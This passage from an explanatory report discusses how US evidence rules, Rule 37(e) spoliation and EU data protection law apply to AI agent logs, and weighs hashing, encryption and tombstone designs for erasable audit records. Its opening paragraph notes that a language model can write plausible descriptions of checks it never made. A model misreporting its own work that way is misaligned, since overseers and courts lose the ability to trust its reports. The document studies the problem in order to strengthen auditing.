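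Agent logs also contain material that these rules and older decisions were not written to cover. The Google Earth case concerned a program that placed a marker at given coordinates. A language model, by contrast, can write a plausible description of checks it never made, and the harness may store that description beside a genuine exit code. The description may survive a hearsay objection because no person wrote it, but that doesn't make it any more reliable. A careful lawyer would ask the court to treat the automatic entries separately from the model's account.

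In August 2025, the committee responsible for the federal rules published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. The rule would apply to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. That evidence would have to meet the reliability tests for expert testimony if the same evidence from a human witness would have to meet them. The rule might not cover a plain list of tool calls, since an ordinary witness can describe what a log contains. It would probably cover an AI reader's conclusion that a log had been altered. The three AI readers in the experiments described earlier wrongly flagged between 5% and 42% of unaltered logs, so a court would have good reason to ask about error rates.

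### When a log has been lost

A different rule, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), can apply if the harness wrote the entry but the firm no longer has it. The rule covers electronic information that a party should have kept because litigation was under way or expected. It applies only if the information was lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and if further discovery can't restore or replace it.

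If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as allowing evidence about the loss. The most severe measures require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, and even serious carelessness isn't enough. If the court finds that intent, it may presume that the lost entry was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against that party.

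| What happened to the 01:15 entry | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
| --- | --- |
| The harness never wrote it | The rule doesn't apply, because nothing was lost |
| The firm deleted it on schedule before expecting any dispute | The rule doesn't apply, because the firm had no duty yet to keep it for litigation |
| The customer threatened to sue and the firm forgot to stop the scheduled deletion | The court may cure any harm, but can't presume the entry was unfavourable |
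| The firm lost it, but the model's provider still has the call | No measures under the rule if the copy fully replaces what was lost |
| An employee deleted it for the firm to keep it from the customer | The court may presume it was unfavourable or decide the case against the firm, if nothing can replace it |

The first row shows an awkward incentive to leave refusals unrecorded. A firm that never records refusals has no such records to lose, so it has less to worry about under Rule 37(e) than a firm that records them and later makes a mistake. Rule 803(7) offsets this to some extent, since a firm that keeps no record of refusals can't readily cite the absence of a recorded refusal in its defence. A contract or another law may also require the firm to create the record. But where no such duty covers an agent, the US rules reward good record-keeping mainly when the records turn out to help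 the firm.

The fourth row depends on how quickly the firm acts, because some providers delete their copies after 30 days. To rely on the provider's copy, a firm would have to export it before a dispute arises, or at least as soon as one seems likely.

### Completeness and personal data

The main objection to complete records is that they collect too much. A log with the full contents of the overnight run would duplicate the customer's correspondence and the bank account numbers. It could also record in great detail the employees who work with the agent.

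EU data protection law limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose and restricts how long it may be kept. The AI Act doesn't override these limits. The July regulation from the European Parliament and Council restates that data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act's duties, apart from two provisions unrelated to logging. Articles 19 and 26 of the Act also let data protection law change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. However, people's right to have their data erased has exceptions where a legal duty requires the processing or where the data is necessary for legal claims. A firm with a duty to keep a log can therefore refuse some erasure requests, but it can't use that duty to justify storing whatever it likes.

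The firm can avoid much of the conflict by treating the number of entries and their contents as separate decisions. A complete record needs an entry for every action inside the boundary, but the entries don't have to contain whole e-mails. Each of the five tool calls in the overnight run could have an entry giving its time, tool and outcome, without any customer correspondence. The firm could use these entries to look for a missing delivery, but not to find out whether a delivered attachment contained bank account numbers. It therefore has to choose what the entries contain based on the questions it expects to answer.

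One compromise is to log hashes in place of contents. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and requires hashes instead, with any raw data kept in a separate, restricted store. An auditor can then check a PDF supplied by the customer against the logged hash, but can't recover a document's contents from the hash alone.

Hashes also protect short or predictable data poorly, because an attacker can hash guesses until one matches. Sharif describes the hash of an action's content as impossible to reverse, but an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values. A computer that tries a million hashes a second would find it in under two minutes. A keyed hash prevents this unless the attacker also has the key. With a keyed hash, though, the auditor needs the key too, and the harness and the mail gateway must share one if anyone is to match their entries.

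Hashes alone would not always satisfy the AI Act either. For remote biometric identification, the text on the European Commission page requires the log to contain the input data behind each match and to identify the people who verified it. Sharif maintains that the Act's record-keeping rules don't require anyone to retain personal data, but a face image is personal data, and a reviewer couldn't tell from its hash whether the match was right.

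Encryption keeps the contents readable for those who hold the key. The firm could encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and compute the hash chain over the encrypted entries. When it has to erase a customer's data, it destroys that customer's key. The encrypted entries remain, so the chain still verifies and the count is unchanged, but nobody can read the contents. However, the firm could also destroy a key to hide misconduct. Giving an outside party a second copy of the key would make this harder, but that party would also have access to the data and would have to delete its copy of the key for any legitimate erasure.

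Sharif's draft instead replaces an erased entry with a *tombstone*, which keeps the original entry's number, time and type and states the reason for deletion. Because the content has changed, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. The tombstone therefore includes the original entry's hash, and the verification software accepts that hash instead of calculating a new one.

The next entry already contains the hash a tombstone needs, so anyone able to edit the log could copy it into a false tombstone and remove an embarrassing entry without breaking the chain. A reader would still see that an entry of a certain type had existed, but couldn't tell whether it was erased at a customer's request or to hide something. The operator should keep the erasure request and its approval where the log's administrators can't edit them. If the tombstone also keeps a hash of the original content, someone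 who still has a copy of that content can later prove what the entry contained.

Short retention protects data best, because deleted data can't leak, but it also prevents later audits. If the firm keeps records for six months, a customer who complains in the eighth month may find nothing left to examine. The firm could keep the contents for a few months and the bare entries for longer, provided it did the same with the mail gateway's log.

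Another option is to compare the two logs within days of each run, have an outside auditor sign the result with the number of matched and unmatched entries, and then delete most of the contents. This preserves evidence of completeness while storing very little personal data. However, a later investigator would have to accept the auditor's work and couldn't use the deleted material to check anything new. If the comparison covered only delivered e-mails, an investigator in the eighth month couldn't look for the one that the harness refused at 01:15.
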